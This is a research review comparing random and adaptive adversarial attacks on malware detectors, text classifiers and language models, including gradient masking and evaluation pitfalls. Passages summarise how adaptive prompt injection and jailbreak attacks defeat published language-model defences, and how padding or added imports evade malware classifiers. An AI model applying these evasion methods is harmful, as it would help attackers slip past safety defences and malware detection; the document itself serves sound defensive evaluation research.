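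On unaltered traces, the sequence GAN's accuracy of 64.55% and false positive rate of 3.85% imply that it detects only about 33% of malware. Its recall under random insertion is 97.35%, and it would be odd if inserting random calls improved detection that much.

Perhaps the researchers counted only traces that the defence had caught before the attack. Random calls might also make a trace resemble the malware-like sequences. Some of these may have been very poor imitations, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that some of the generated sequences contained only one type of call. Testing benign traces with the same insertions would have helped distinguish these explanations. The researchers consider the defence unusable in practice.

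### What changed between the ensembles

The ensembles provide a cleaner comparison because some pairs differ in only one respect. The table shows how adversarial recall changed, in percentage points.

| Change | Random insertion | Substitute model | White-box | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add attacked traces to the regular ensemble's training | +15.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +1.52 |
| Add attacked traces to the subsequence ensemble's training | +13.79 | 0 | 0 | +4.47 |
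| Give the regular ensemble staggered stretches of the trace | +1.01 | −16.21 | +38.36 | +3.07 |

Adding attacked traces to the training data greatly improved the ensembles' results on the random test but hardly changed their results on the two ordinary gradient attacks. Staggering the stretches raised white-box recall by 38 points and lowered recall against the substitute by 16, but changed the random result by only one point. A developer guided by the random test would have kept the first change and probably dismissed the second.

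The staggered ensemble may do well against the white-box attack because that attack fits its insertions to one window. The insertions may no longer work when the other LSTMs receive the same calls in different positions. Examples from a substitute model already had to fool a model other than the one that supplied the gradient, so they may be less sensitive to position. The results don't directly support either explanation.

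Six of the eleven defences are more robust to white-box attacks than to substitute-model attacks, four show the reverse, and adversarial signatures score almost the same on both. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the first pattern as the usual one. They suggest that adversarial examples that transfer between models differ from those that don't, perhaps because the inserted calls are closer in meaning to the original ones, but they leave this to future work.

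### Rank correlations across the eleven defences

A rank correlation measures how similarly two attacks order the defences. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between a defence's two ranks:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of defences. With 11 defences, the denominator is 11 × 120 = 1,320. In the table, rank 1 is the highest recall and tied defences share the average of their ranks. The number in brackets is the squared difference from the random rank.

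| Defence | Random | Adaptive (*d*²) | Substitute (*d*²) | White-box (*d*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial signatures | 1 | 10 (81) | 1 (0) | 6 (25) |
| Adversarial ensemble | 2 | 5 (9) | 2 (0) | 9 (49) |
| Adversarial subsequence ensemble | 3 | 2 (1) | 6.5 (12.25) | 3.5 (0.25) |
| Sequence squeezing | 4 | 1 (9) | 10 (36) | 2 (4) |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 11 (36) | 11 (36) | 8 (9) |
| Sequence GAN | 6 | 8 (4) | 5 (1) | 7 (1) |
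| Bagging ensemble | 7 | 7 (0) | 3 (16) | 11 (16) |
| Subsequence ensemble | 8 | 4 (16) | 6.5 (2.25) | 3.5 (20.25) |
| Regular ensemble | 9 | 6 (9) | 4 (25) | 10 (1) |
| Bagging subsequence ensemble | 10 | 3 (49) | 8 (4) | 5 (25) |
| Nearest neighbour | 11 | 9 (4) | 9 (4) | 1 (100) |
| Sum of *d*² | | 218 | 136.5 | 250.5 |

The correlation between random insertion and the adaptive attack is 1 − 1,308/1,320, or about 0.01. It is about 0.38 for the substitute-model attack and −0.14 for the white-box attack. Correcting for ties leaves these figures unchanged to two decimal places.

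Eleven defences are too few to establish that the true relationship is zero. Even if they were independent, a correlation near 0.01 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.6. When one defence is left out at a time, the correlation ranges from −0.15 (without sequence squeezing) to 0.30 (without adversarial signatures).

The defences are also not independent, because six of them are ensembles of the same kind of LSTM. The three without staggered stretches have white-box recalls of 47.90%, 47.91% and 47.92%, so their order in that column is not meaningful. A difference of 0.01 points is about two traces in 18,000 but less than one in 3,000, which suggests that the researchers ran the gradient attacks on the full test set. Averaging the six into two groups, with and without staggering, leaves seven rows. The correlation between random and adaptive recall is then about −0.18, again with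 a very wide interval.

Recall under one gradient attack is also a poor guide to recall under another. White-box and substitute-model recall have a correlation of about −0.56, so a defence that does well against one attack tends to do badly against the other. The correlation with adaptive recall is 0.34 for white-box recall and −0.15 for substitute-model recall. In this small sample, no ordinary attack reliably predicts results under the adaptive one, and even an attack that uses gradients can give a misleading ranking if it ignores the defence.

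### The fall "from 99.9% to 15%"

According to the study's abstract, sequence squeezing reduces the attack's effectiveness "from 99.9% to 15%". The closest figure in the results is a 13% evasion rate for white-box attacks. With the same defence, the rate is 51% for substitute-model attacks and 61% for the best adaptive attacks.

*Sequence Squeezing* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), the conference version, repeats the figure in its abstract and adds that the method outperformed all of the baselines. In the 2019 results, however, nearest neighbour does slightly better in the white-box column. The 2021 abstract mentions only three baselines, so it may refer to a different comparison.

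Sequence squeezing performs best against adaptive attacks, by more than 11 points. The researchers attribute this to the smaller set of call types, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to change the input. The defence also adds only 0.1 points to the false positive rate and requires two runs of one model, whereas an ensemble requires nine models. These are good reasons to prefer it to the other defences in the study, even though the headline figure greatly overstates how well it works against an informed attacker.

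### How an adaptive attack is designed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fully specified the defence, by an attacker who uses that knowledge and is limited only by the threat model. For the LSTM, the threat model would still require the attacker to insert calls without breaking the program.

Let *A*(*x*) be the set of altered sequences that the rules allow for a malicious input *x*. An ordinary attack looks for an *x*′ in *A*(*x*) that the classifier *f* labels benign. If the defence adds an alarm *g*, the attacker needs both

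$$f(x')=\text{benign}\quad\text{and}\quad g(x')=\text{no alarm}.$$

The adaptive attacker searches for inputs that the classifier labels benign and the alarm misses, while a non-adaptive attacker searches only for a benign label. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 of the allowed sequences benign and the alarm catches 900 of them. If the non-adaptive attack is equally likely to find any of the 1,000, the defence will have 90% recall. An adaptive attack that always finds one of the remaining 100 will reduce recall to zero, even though the classifier and alarm are unchanged.

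The evaluator therefore has to work out what assumption the defence relies on. Nearest neighbour relies on the attacker making small changes, and adversarial signatures rely on the attacker creating runs that the defender has seen before. The evaluator then checks whether an attacker could break that assumption within the rules, and writes a search goal that covers the whole defended system. If the search fails, the evaluator must also consider whether the search was too weak, for example because of gradient masking.

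If the defender changes the defence in response to an attack, the evaluator needs a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares the final adaptive attack to testing a model on data held back from training. Adjusting the defence until it stops one fixed attack is like training the model on the test data.

The same paper recommends trying several attacks and recording, for each input, whether any of them succeeds. The 2019 study instead reports only the adaptive attack with the lowest average recall. Suppose one attack evades detection on files 1 to 5 out of ten and another on files 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves recall at 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on eight files, so recall falls to 20%. The adaptive figures in the 2019 table may be too high for this reason.

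Even researchers who attempt adaptive attacks often leave them incomplete. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. They found no single strategy that was enough for all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand.

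In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) disagreed in part, arguing that such attacks consist of reusable components that a program can search through and combine. They tested their tool on 24 defences. It clearly outperformed a standard collection of attacks on 10 of them and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14. A serious evaluation therefore takes less work, but a tool can search only the combinations its designers provided for.

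### Does a partial defence raise the attacker's costs?

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that partial defences are worthwhile because they force attackers to spend more effort. They also consider adaptive attacks harder to carry out in malware detection. The domain does constrain attackers, since calls can't be adjusted by tiny amounts and the altered program still has to work.

The adaptive attacks in their own study were already limited to inserting calls, and recall was still below 39% for every defence. Some of the work also needs to be done only once. In the 2017 paper, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that all 18,000 modified samples kept their original behaviour, and that the work of making inserted calls harmless did not have to be repeated for each program. Designing an attack around a defence may take an expert a long time, but others can reuse it if many organisations deploy the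 same defence.

The added difficulty for the attacker also looks modest when measured in attempts. If each attempt against sequence squeezing independently succeeds 61% of the time, an attacker needs about 1.6 attempts on average, compared with about 1.1 against adversarial training. This calculation favours the attacker by assuming that failures have no consequences. A defender who investigates every alarm could benefit greatly from a 39% chance of catching the first attempt, especially if the alarm exposes the attacker's other programs.

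The protection a partial defence provides depends on how long attackers keep trying. A recent example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes for someone else. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when attackers could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. The smaller budget did limit the attackers, which partly supports the cost argument, but the 87% figure applies only to attackers who stop at 150 queries.

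### Language-model defences against stronger attacks

The same evaluation problem has returned on a larger scale with language models. Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which are not adapted to that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

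One defence let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but 96% in the new evaluation. Another failed 76% of the time against a strong general attack, where the attacker had no explicit knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues compare their results for defences trained on known attacks with an earlier finding from image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to new ones. They say that meaningful robustness has come only from generating new attacks against the model throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack included. The 2019 study's adversarial training used a fixed set, so its poor result against an adaptive attacker fits this pattern.

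They also treat the attacker's computing effort differently from Rosenberg and colleagues. They assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to find out whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure by this standard. They still see some practical value in filters that block unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody mistakes them for a complete defence.

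The size of the gap depends on the model and the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. Averaged across defences, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model and by 11.5 points on a Llama model. Both increases are much smaller than most in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but some of the defences that looked best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

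Fixed attacks on language models are stronger tests than random insertion in one respect, because people wrote them to work against some earlier model. But they share random insertion's main limitation, which is that they don't change in response to the defence.

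## Random and targeted attacks on byte, text and import-list classifiers

Most of the figures so far come from one LSTM and one group of researchers, so the gap between random and chosen edits could be specific to API call traces. Other researchers have run both kinds of attack on classifiers that read import lists, raw bytes or ordinary text. They also found a gap, but it ranges from one percentage point to more than ninety.

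### Three ways to choose the same number of imports

The best-matched comparison is in *Learning to Look Benign*, the import-list study whose random and popular additions came up earlier. The researchers also built a learned generator, which takes a malware file's import list and ranks the missing functions by how much each should help the file pass as a chosen category of benign software, such as office tools. The attacker adds the top *k*. (The study calls this attack "targeted" because it aims at a particular wrong label, a narrower sense of the word than the one used here.)

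The detector combines random forests with logistic regressions. Because forests have no useful gradient, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the detector's scores and used that network's gradient to train the generator. They compared the three methods over 20 runs. The table gives the average share of malware still caught.

| Functions added (*k*) | Random | Most popular | Learned generator |
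|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 77.4% | 58.8% |
| 15 | 87.5% | 73.8% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 86.6% | 61.3% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 49.5% | 5.4% |

With 15 functions, the generator halved the detection rate and random additions did nothing.

The middle method uses only counts of what benign programs import and a second classifier, trained only on benign software, that picks the category the malware already most resembles. It uses neither gradients nor the detector's output. Knowledge of benign software therefore accounts for almost half of the gap between random additions and the generator at *k* = 50, and about a third at *k* = 15. The generator needed between 10 and 15 functions to match the 43% evasion rate of 50 popular ones.

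The popular method may even be at a slight disadvantage. It picks the same *k* functions for every file in a category, and a piece of malware may already import some of them. The researchers do not say whether they replace those with the next functions on the list, so this method may sometimes add fewer than *k* new functions.

Uniform draws are especially weak on this data because the detector has had little chance to learn what most of the functions indicate. The average program imports about 93 of the 2,713 functions, so a function drawn at random appears on average in about 3% of programs.

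Adding more functions hardly affected detection when they were chosen at random, but it cut detection from 75% to 5% when the generator chose them. These results support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of functions drives evasion, but not their conclusion that the number doesn't.

The three methods make changes of the same size but use different amounts of information about the detector. To train the imitation network, the researchers used the detector's full scores on the whole training set, about 2,660 programs, and they tuned the generator by measuring how well it fooled the detector. They do not establish how well the attack would work for someone who could only send queries. The generator's results also varied more than those of random additions. At *k* = 15, the standard deviation of the detection rate between runs was 20 points for the generator and 4 for random additions.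 With 20 runs, the margin on the generator's average is about 9 points either way, well below the 44-point gap between the two methods.

### What the random control adds, and where it is missing

The random method also helps interpret the study's targeting results. With 20 or more functions added, about 99% of the malware that passed as benign landed in the intended category. With random additions, the figure was already 78% to 87%, so the 99% is weaker evidence of precise aim than it seems. The detector would have missed most of the randomly altered files anyway, and the attacker had chosen the category they already resembled.

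In a further test, the researchers added 50 generator-chosen imports to ten real malware files and submitted the files to VirusTotal. The average number of security products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. This time they had no random control. Adding imports to a real file means rebuilding part of it, which could affect detection by some products whatever the imports are. Rebuilding the ten files in the same way with random imports would have separated the effect of rebuilding from the effect of the generator's choices.

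### Random padding at the end of a file

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, made an early comparison of this kind on MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes. They added up to 10,000 bytes of padding to the end of each of 200 malware files, where it does not affect the program. One attack used random bytes. The other started from random bytes and then used the gradient to replace them one at a time, in up to 20 passes over the padding.

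Both attacks use the same position and the same cap, so they differ mainly in how they choose the bytes. The gradient attack evaded detection for 60% of files. Kolosnjaji and colleagues call random bytes "not really effective" and show the random attack's success rate only in a graph.

*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) puts that random rate at up to 15%. When Suciu and colleagues ran the random attack themselves, it never succeeded, which they took as a failure to reproduce the earlier result. The results may differ because the two studies counted different files. Suciu and colleagues attacked only files that the network had caught. Kolosnjaji and colleagues chose files by size and do not mention this condition. Their network caught an average of 84.7% of malware, so it missed about 15% before any bytes were added. If those missed files are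 counted in both the random rate and the 60%, the gradient attack worked on about 53% of the malware that the network had originally caught, and random padding worked on hardly any of it.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe 10,000 bytes of padding as less than 1% of the input. The network's input has a million positions, most of them empty for a short file. For a program of 100,000 bytes, the same padding would be 10% of its length.

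### Twelve random tests, all at zero

Suciu and colleagues trained or obtained three versions of MalConv with different training sets. The smallest set, Mini, came from a sample of 8,598 programs chosen to resemble the data in the earlier study. The public EMBER data set supplied 900,000 training files, and the largest set, Full, had 12.5 million. For each version, they took 400 malware files it had detected and added between 500 and 10,000 bytes to the end of each file.

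They tried random bytes, bytes copied from the start of benign files, and bytes chosen with the gradient. Their gradient attack is cruder than the earlier one. It fills the padding with random bytes, calculates the gradient once and changes all the bytes together. The table gives the success rates.

| Bytes added | Random (all three) | Benign: Mini / EMBER / Full | Gradient: Mini / EMBER / Full |
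|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 4% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 13% / 13% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 5% / 1% / 0% | 2% / 18% / 30% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 6% / 2% / 1% | 2% / 26% / 52% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 9% / 2% / 1% | 1% / 33% / 71% |

Random perturbation had no successes in any of the twelve tests, although the gradient attack fooled the same models between 1% and 71% of the time. Zero successes in 400 files puts the average success rate of random perturbation below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence, but does not show which model is weakest.

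MalConv's design helps explain the zeros. The network divides a file into blocks of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each block. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, so at most 128 blocks affect the label. Random padding that never produces the strongest response does not change the network's output. Chosen padding can produce stronger responses than the original program, replacing the ones that identified it as malware. Suciu and colleagues describe this as a serious weakness, because the network also discards where in the file each response came from.

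### When the gradient attack is the weak one

The gap on the Mini model is only a point or two, but this is poor evidence that the model is robust. Mini was the least accurate of the three models, and Suciu and colleagues believe it had badly overfitted its training data. They suggest that one gradient calculation gave too little information for so many changes at once, and that recalculating after each byte would work better.

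In the table, copied benign bytes succeeded against the Mini model 9% of the time, and gradient-chosen bytes 1%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could also have copied benign bytes, so the 1% figure understates what such an attacker can do. A tester who compared only random and gradient padding would have found success rates of 0% and 1%, and might have concluded that the model resisted both.

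Suciu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the multi-pass gradient attack, but none of their altered files evaded detection, whereas the earlier study reported 60% evasion. They marked the empty part of the input with a special token instead of the byte value 0 used in the earlier study. They also noticed that some bytes kept cycling through the same values. It isn't clear what caused the different results, but a gradient attack may fail because of a flaw in the attack rather than because the classifier is robust.

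An attacker without access to the target model did no better. Suciu and colleagues took altered files that fooled the EMBER model and tested them on the Full model, and vice versa. At most 2 of 400 evaded detection. For an outsider limited to this one-step attack, chosen padding is barely more effective than random padding. Against the LSTM, by contrast, attacks built on a substitute model worked nearly as well as those built on the original. Suciu and colleagues left stronger, multi-step attacks for later work.

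The position of the changed bytes also affects an attack's success. Kolosnjaji and colleagues found that the gradient was much larger for bytes near the start of a file than near the end. When Suciu and colleagues changed about 1,000 unused bytes inside the file, they fooled the Full model for 27% of files, compared with around 20% for the same amount of padding. Neither group tried random values in those places, so the 0% success rates for random bytes apply only to the end of a file.

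### Changing a tenth of the words

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest gaps between random and targeted attacks on text classifiers. It tests logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM, trained on film reviews or on online comments labelled for toxicity. The random baseline changes a randomly chosen 10% of the words. The targeted attack ranks the words by gradient, then makes small changes in that order, such as misspellings or near-synonyms, until the label flips.

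| Text | Classifier | Random success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Logistic regression | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| | Convolutional | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| | LSTM | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | Logistic regression | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| | Convolutional | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| | LSTM | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
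| Online comments | Logistic regression | 1.4% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| | Convolutional | 0.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| | LSTM | 0.9% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

The two attacks make changes of similar but not equal size. The random attack always changes 10% of the words. TextBugger has no such limit and stops when it succeeds, unless the new text has drifted too far from the original in meaning. In three of the nine cases it changed more than 10% of the words on average, but the excess was only a fraction of a percentage point, which cannot explain a gap of 80 points.

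The long reviews average about 216 words, and TextBugger changed around 10 words in each. If 10 particular words had to change, a random choice of 22 would include about one of them on average. The rest would be words like "the" or parts of plot descriptions.

However, TextBugger's advantage over the random baseline isn't due to the gradient alone. For each word, TextBugger tries five kinds of change and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right label. It also checks the label after each word to decide whether to stop. The random baseline apparently does neither, so the two attacks differ in how they choose words, how they choose edits and when they stop. A fairer control would pick words at random and then follow the rest of TextBugger's procedure.

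Results for an earlier attack, DeepWordBug, hint at what such a comparison might find. DeepWordBug picks important words but, according to Li and colleagues, chooses the change to each word at random. When it altered 10% of the words in long film reviews, it fooled ten sentiment classifiers, most of them online services, with a median success rate of about 57%. TextBugger's gradient-free version had success rates between 66% and 100% on the same ten. This suggests that most of an attack's success comes from finding the right words, but the evidence is limited because Li and colleagues did not run the random baseline on those ten classifiers.

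They also tested two gradient attacks borrowed from image research, which calculate an ideal change and then look for the nearest real word. These succeeded 24% to 41% of the time on the models in the table. The gap on the long-review LSTM would have been about 25, 31 or 86 points, depending on which gradient attack a developer chose.

### 1,280 random tries against a language model

A random attack with many more tries should succeed more often. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) allowed their random attack up to 1,280 tries per input. They turned Pythia language models of ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, including spam detection and film reviews. Both of their attacks add ten tokens to the text. The success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

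The random attack redraws all ten tokens on each try and stops at the first success. The gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with arbitrary tokens and improves them in rounds. Each round uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, tests 128 candidates on the model and keeps the best one for the next round.

On three of the tasks, GCG ran for ten rounds and tested 1,280 candidates, the same number as the random tries. Howe and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that they chose 1,280 so that both attacks would use the model equally. They estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the ten gradient calculations add only about 2% to the total. No other study here matches the computing effort of the two attacks as closely.

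On the other three tasks, the random attack was allowed more candidate tests than GCG. The researchers cut GCG to two rounds, or 256 tests, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, but left the random attack at 1,280. That they had to weaken GCG suggests the random attack had not matched it, but they show the random success rates only in graphs, so there is no exact figure to compare with the other studies.

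This attack used up to 1,280 draws per input, so its success rate is not comparable with the 0.5% to 2.7% for random word changes.

### Does a larger model resist both attacks?

Larger models usually resist GCG better, but not always. On film reviews, ten rounds of GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues report a similarly noisy trend for random tokens.

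They also measured how much the attacker gains from extra computing. With success rate ρ and computing effort κ, they fit

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

While ρ is small, it grows roughly as κ to the power *a*. If each random draw had the same small chance of succeeding on every input, *a* would be about 1, and doubling the tries would double the successes. A lower *a* would mean that the successes come mostly from a few easy inputs.

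Model size affects this slope differently under the two attacks. With GCG, the gradient attack, model size made little difference to the gain from extra computing on two tasks, deciding whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer. With random tokens, attackers gained less from extra effort against larger models on the password task, but more on the word-length task. The random results alone would therefore suggest opposite effects of scale on the two tasks, and neither effect holds for GCG.

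The versions of the paper also differ on whether training on random-token attacks protects a model from GCG. In an appendix to the early version, only the larger models gained protection within ten rounds of training. In the 2025 conference version, retitled *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, smaller models benefited more. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues and that seeing many odd endings is therefore enough to help them.

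A change in the training schedule may also explain the difference. The later version gives each model size a similar amount of computing, with up to 250 rounds for the smallest and five for the largest. The early version compared all sizes over the same ten rounds. Each finding could be right for its own schedule, so citations of this result need to specify the version.

### The studies side by side

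The table uses the share of originally caught inputs where possible. The import-list figures are calculated from the detection rates, assuming that files missed at the start stay missed.

| Study and input | Random | Targeted | How well the budgets match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Look Benign*, 15 imports | about 0% | 50% | Same number added |
| The same, 50 imports | 2% | 94% | Same number added |
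| Kolosnjaji and colleagues, bytes | up to 15%, perhaps all missed beforehand | 60%, perhaps 53% | Same cap, but more passes for the gradient attack |
| Suciu and colleagues, 10,000 bytes | 0% | 1%, 33% and 71% | Same number added, one gradient step |
| Li and colleagues, words | 0.5–2.7% | 80–95% | 10% of words against an average of 4–11%, with different stopping rules |
| Howe and colleagues, ten tokens | In graphs only | Under 20% to almost 100% on film reviews | Same length; equal model use on three tasks, five times more for random on the others |

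Random edits evaded the LSTM for about 23% of traces, a higher rate than in most of these studies. One likely reason is that inserted calls push many of the original calls out of a window, whereas padding and extra imports leave the original evidence in place, and changing a tenth of the words leaves most of it. The LSTM test also stopped as soon as the attack succeeded, which gave random edits more chances to succeed. No study has varied these two factors separately, and the classifiers differ in many other ways.

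The targeted column varies even more, partly because of the attack rather than the classifier. The gap is small only in the Mini model's row, where the gradient attack did worse than copied benign bytes. A tester should try a stronger attack on the same model before treating a small gap as a sign of robustness.

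## When random perturbation does give useful evidence

Random edits that fool a classifier are good evidence that it isn't robust, although failed edits are only weak evidence that it is. A random insertion test on the undefended LSTM produces hundreds of altered traces that the detector labels benign, and it doesn't matter how crudely they were made. A developer whose classifier fails this test can start repairing it without running a gradient attack.

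The random result is also a check on the gradient attack. An attacker who has the gradient can always ignore it and insert calls at random, so the best gradient attack cannot do worse than random insertion with the same cap and number of tries. If a gradient attack does worse, either the attack is faulty or the model's gradients are misleading.

### Gradient masking

A model with gradient masking has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, but inputs that fool it still exist. Suppose a developer rounded the LSTM's score to 0 or 1 at the cut-off for malware. Every label would stay the same, so random insertion would still evade the detector on 23% of traces. But the derivative of a rounded score is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient attack would have no direction to match. It would instead select the call type that changes the window least, which is a copy of the call already in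 that position. Because the attack would only duplicate calls, its evasion rate would probably fall far below 99.99%, and the developer might report a large improvement. An attack that used a substitute model trained on the detector's labels would still work as well as before, because those labels would not have changed.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about image classifiers: a model's adversarial examples can remain after it is made non-differentiable.

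*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of masking that follow from a defence's design, and a way round each.

| Kind of gradient | Cause | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered (missing or wrong) | A step such as rounding, or numerical instability | Run the step as usual, but use the derivative of a smooth approximation to it |
| Stochastic (different on every run) | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
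| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of repeated network evaluations | Rewrite the problem so that the attack need not differentiate through the chain |

The paper examined nine defences from one 2018 machine learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on one of these effects. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

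It also lists five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps;
- an attack without access to the model beats one with access;
- an attack with no size limit fails to reach 100%;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack does not;
- a larger cap does not raise the success rate.

For the random sampling check, the paper suggests 100,000 draws or more. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 for each input, and they want attacks compared input by input. Average success rates can hide evasions that a gradient attack missed. Suppose a gradient attack evades detection on 60 files out of 100 and random insertion on 20. Those rates look normal, but if the gradient attack failed on 15 of the 20 files where random insertion succeeded, then random insertion found evasions for 15 of the gradient attack's 40 failures.

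### Three defences that random insertion evaded more often

This warning sign appears in the 2019 results of Rosenberg and colleagues, although they do not discuss it. Random insertion evaded three of their eleven defences more often than the white-box attack did under the same cap.

| Defence | Random insertion | White-box | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 59.44% | 11.22% | 88.32% |
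| Bagging subsequence ensemble | 21.00% | 13.74% | 75.85% |
| Subsequence ensemble | 14.45% | 13.73% | 77.28% |

The attack is probably at fault, as it seems to have followed the gradient of the undefended LSTM. Nearest neighbour has no useful gradient of its own, because its label changes abruptly when a different training trace becomes the closest. The adaptive column confirms that the white-box figures were far too low for all three.

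There was no such warning for the other eight defences, but most were no better. Against sequence squeezing, random insertion did worse than the white-box attack, as expected, yet the best adaptive attack evaded the defence 61% of the time. There is therefore good reason to distrust a gradient attack that does worse than random perturbation, but a better result doesn't make the attack trustworthy.

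Gradients also predict the effect of changing tokens less accurately than the effect of changing pixels. When random insertion succeeds more often than a gradient attack on a sequence classifier, the cause could therefore be the attack's approximations or gradient masking. Running the same attack code on a model it is known to defeat can help distinguish them. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably at fault.

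### Obscurity to a weak attack

Uesato and colleagues have a name for the gap between a classifier's true weakness and what an attack reveals. If *L* is the model's loss on the worst allowed inputs and *L̂*(*f*) is its loss on the inputs that attack *f* finds, then

$$\text{obscurity}(f)=L-\hat{L}(f).$$

If we use evasion rate as the loss, the undefended LSTM's worst case is 100%, because the white-box attack reached that rate. Random insertion reached 22.97%, so the detector's obscurity to it, the gap between the two rates, is about 77 percentage points. This gap comes from the weakness of random insertion, since nobody designed the LSTM to hide anything.

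The worst case is usually unknown, and so is the obscurity. Uesato and colleagues advise evaluators to ask whether an attack would find adversarial inputs if the model had any, which they can often answer in advance. Random insertion would find such inputs only if they were common.

Experiments on image defences by Uesato and colleagues show how large the gap can be. One defence used a neural network to clean each image before classification, and had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. The defended classifier kept 75% accuracy when they built their attack on the undefended classifier, but accuracy fell to 0% when they also ran the gradient through the cleaning network. The white-box column in the 2019 malware study has the same flaw as the first test.

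Another defence compressed images as JPEG files, which leaves no usable gradient. Its accuracy was only 15% against an attack built on the undefended model and 0% against a search that needed no gradient.

### Defences that pass the usual checks

A defence can show none of the five warning signs and still lack genuine robustness, although some researchers have treated the signs as a complete test. *Obfuscated Gradients* warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a case it misses.

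Popovic and colleagues tested parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside an image network and learns how much to add. According to the paper that introduced it, the defence shows none of the five signs. They trained a 50-layer network on 100 image classes, with and without the noise, and attacked both versions with ten gradient steps. At the larger of two perturbation sizes, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost 10 points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so by this measure the noise had made it slightly weaker.

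They relied on the earlier paper for the five checks and did not report repeating them, but it is easy to see how a defence could pass. The fourth sign appears only when the gradient attack does worse than random sampling. The noise had made the gradient attack less effective but far from useless, so random sampling could still lose to it by a wide margin.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another fault that the usual checks do not detect. Many attacks try to raise a wrong label's score while lowering the right label's score. If one score's gradient is much larger than the other's, it can send the attack in the wrong direction. In the paper's one-dimensional example, an input starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −2 and +2. The combined gradient leads to +2, where the label is still right, although moving towards −2 would change it. A few random draws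 would probably find that change in one dimension, but they would help little with an image, which has thousands of dimensions.

Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the two scores separately before combining them. For 6 of 17 defences, measured robustness was more than 2 points lower than under the best existing single attack. This error is much smaller than the collapses of 2018, but large enough to change a ranking of similar defences.

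### Random search that uses feedback

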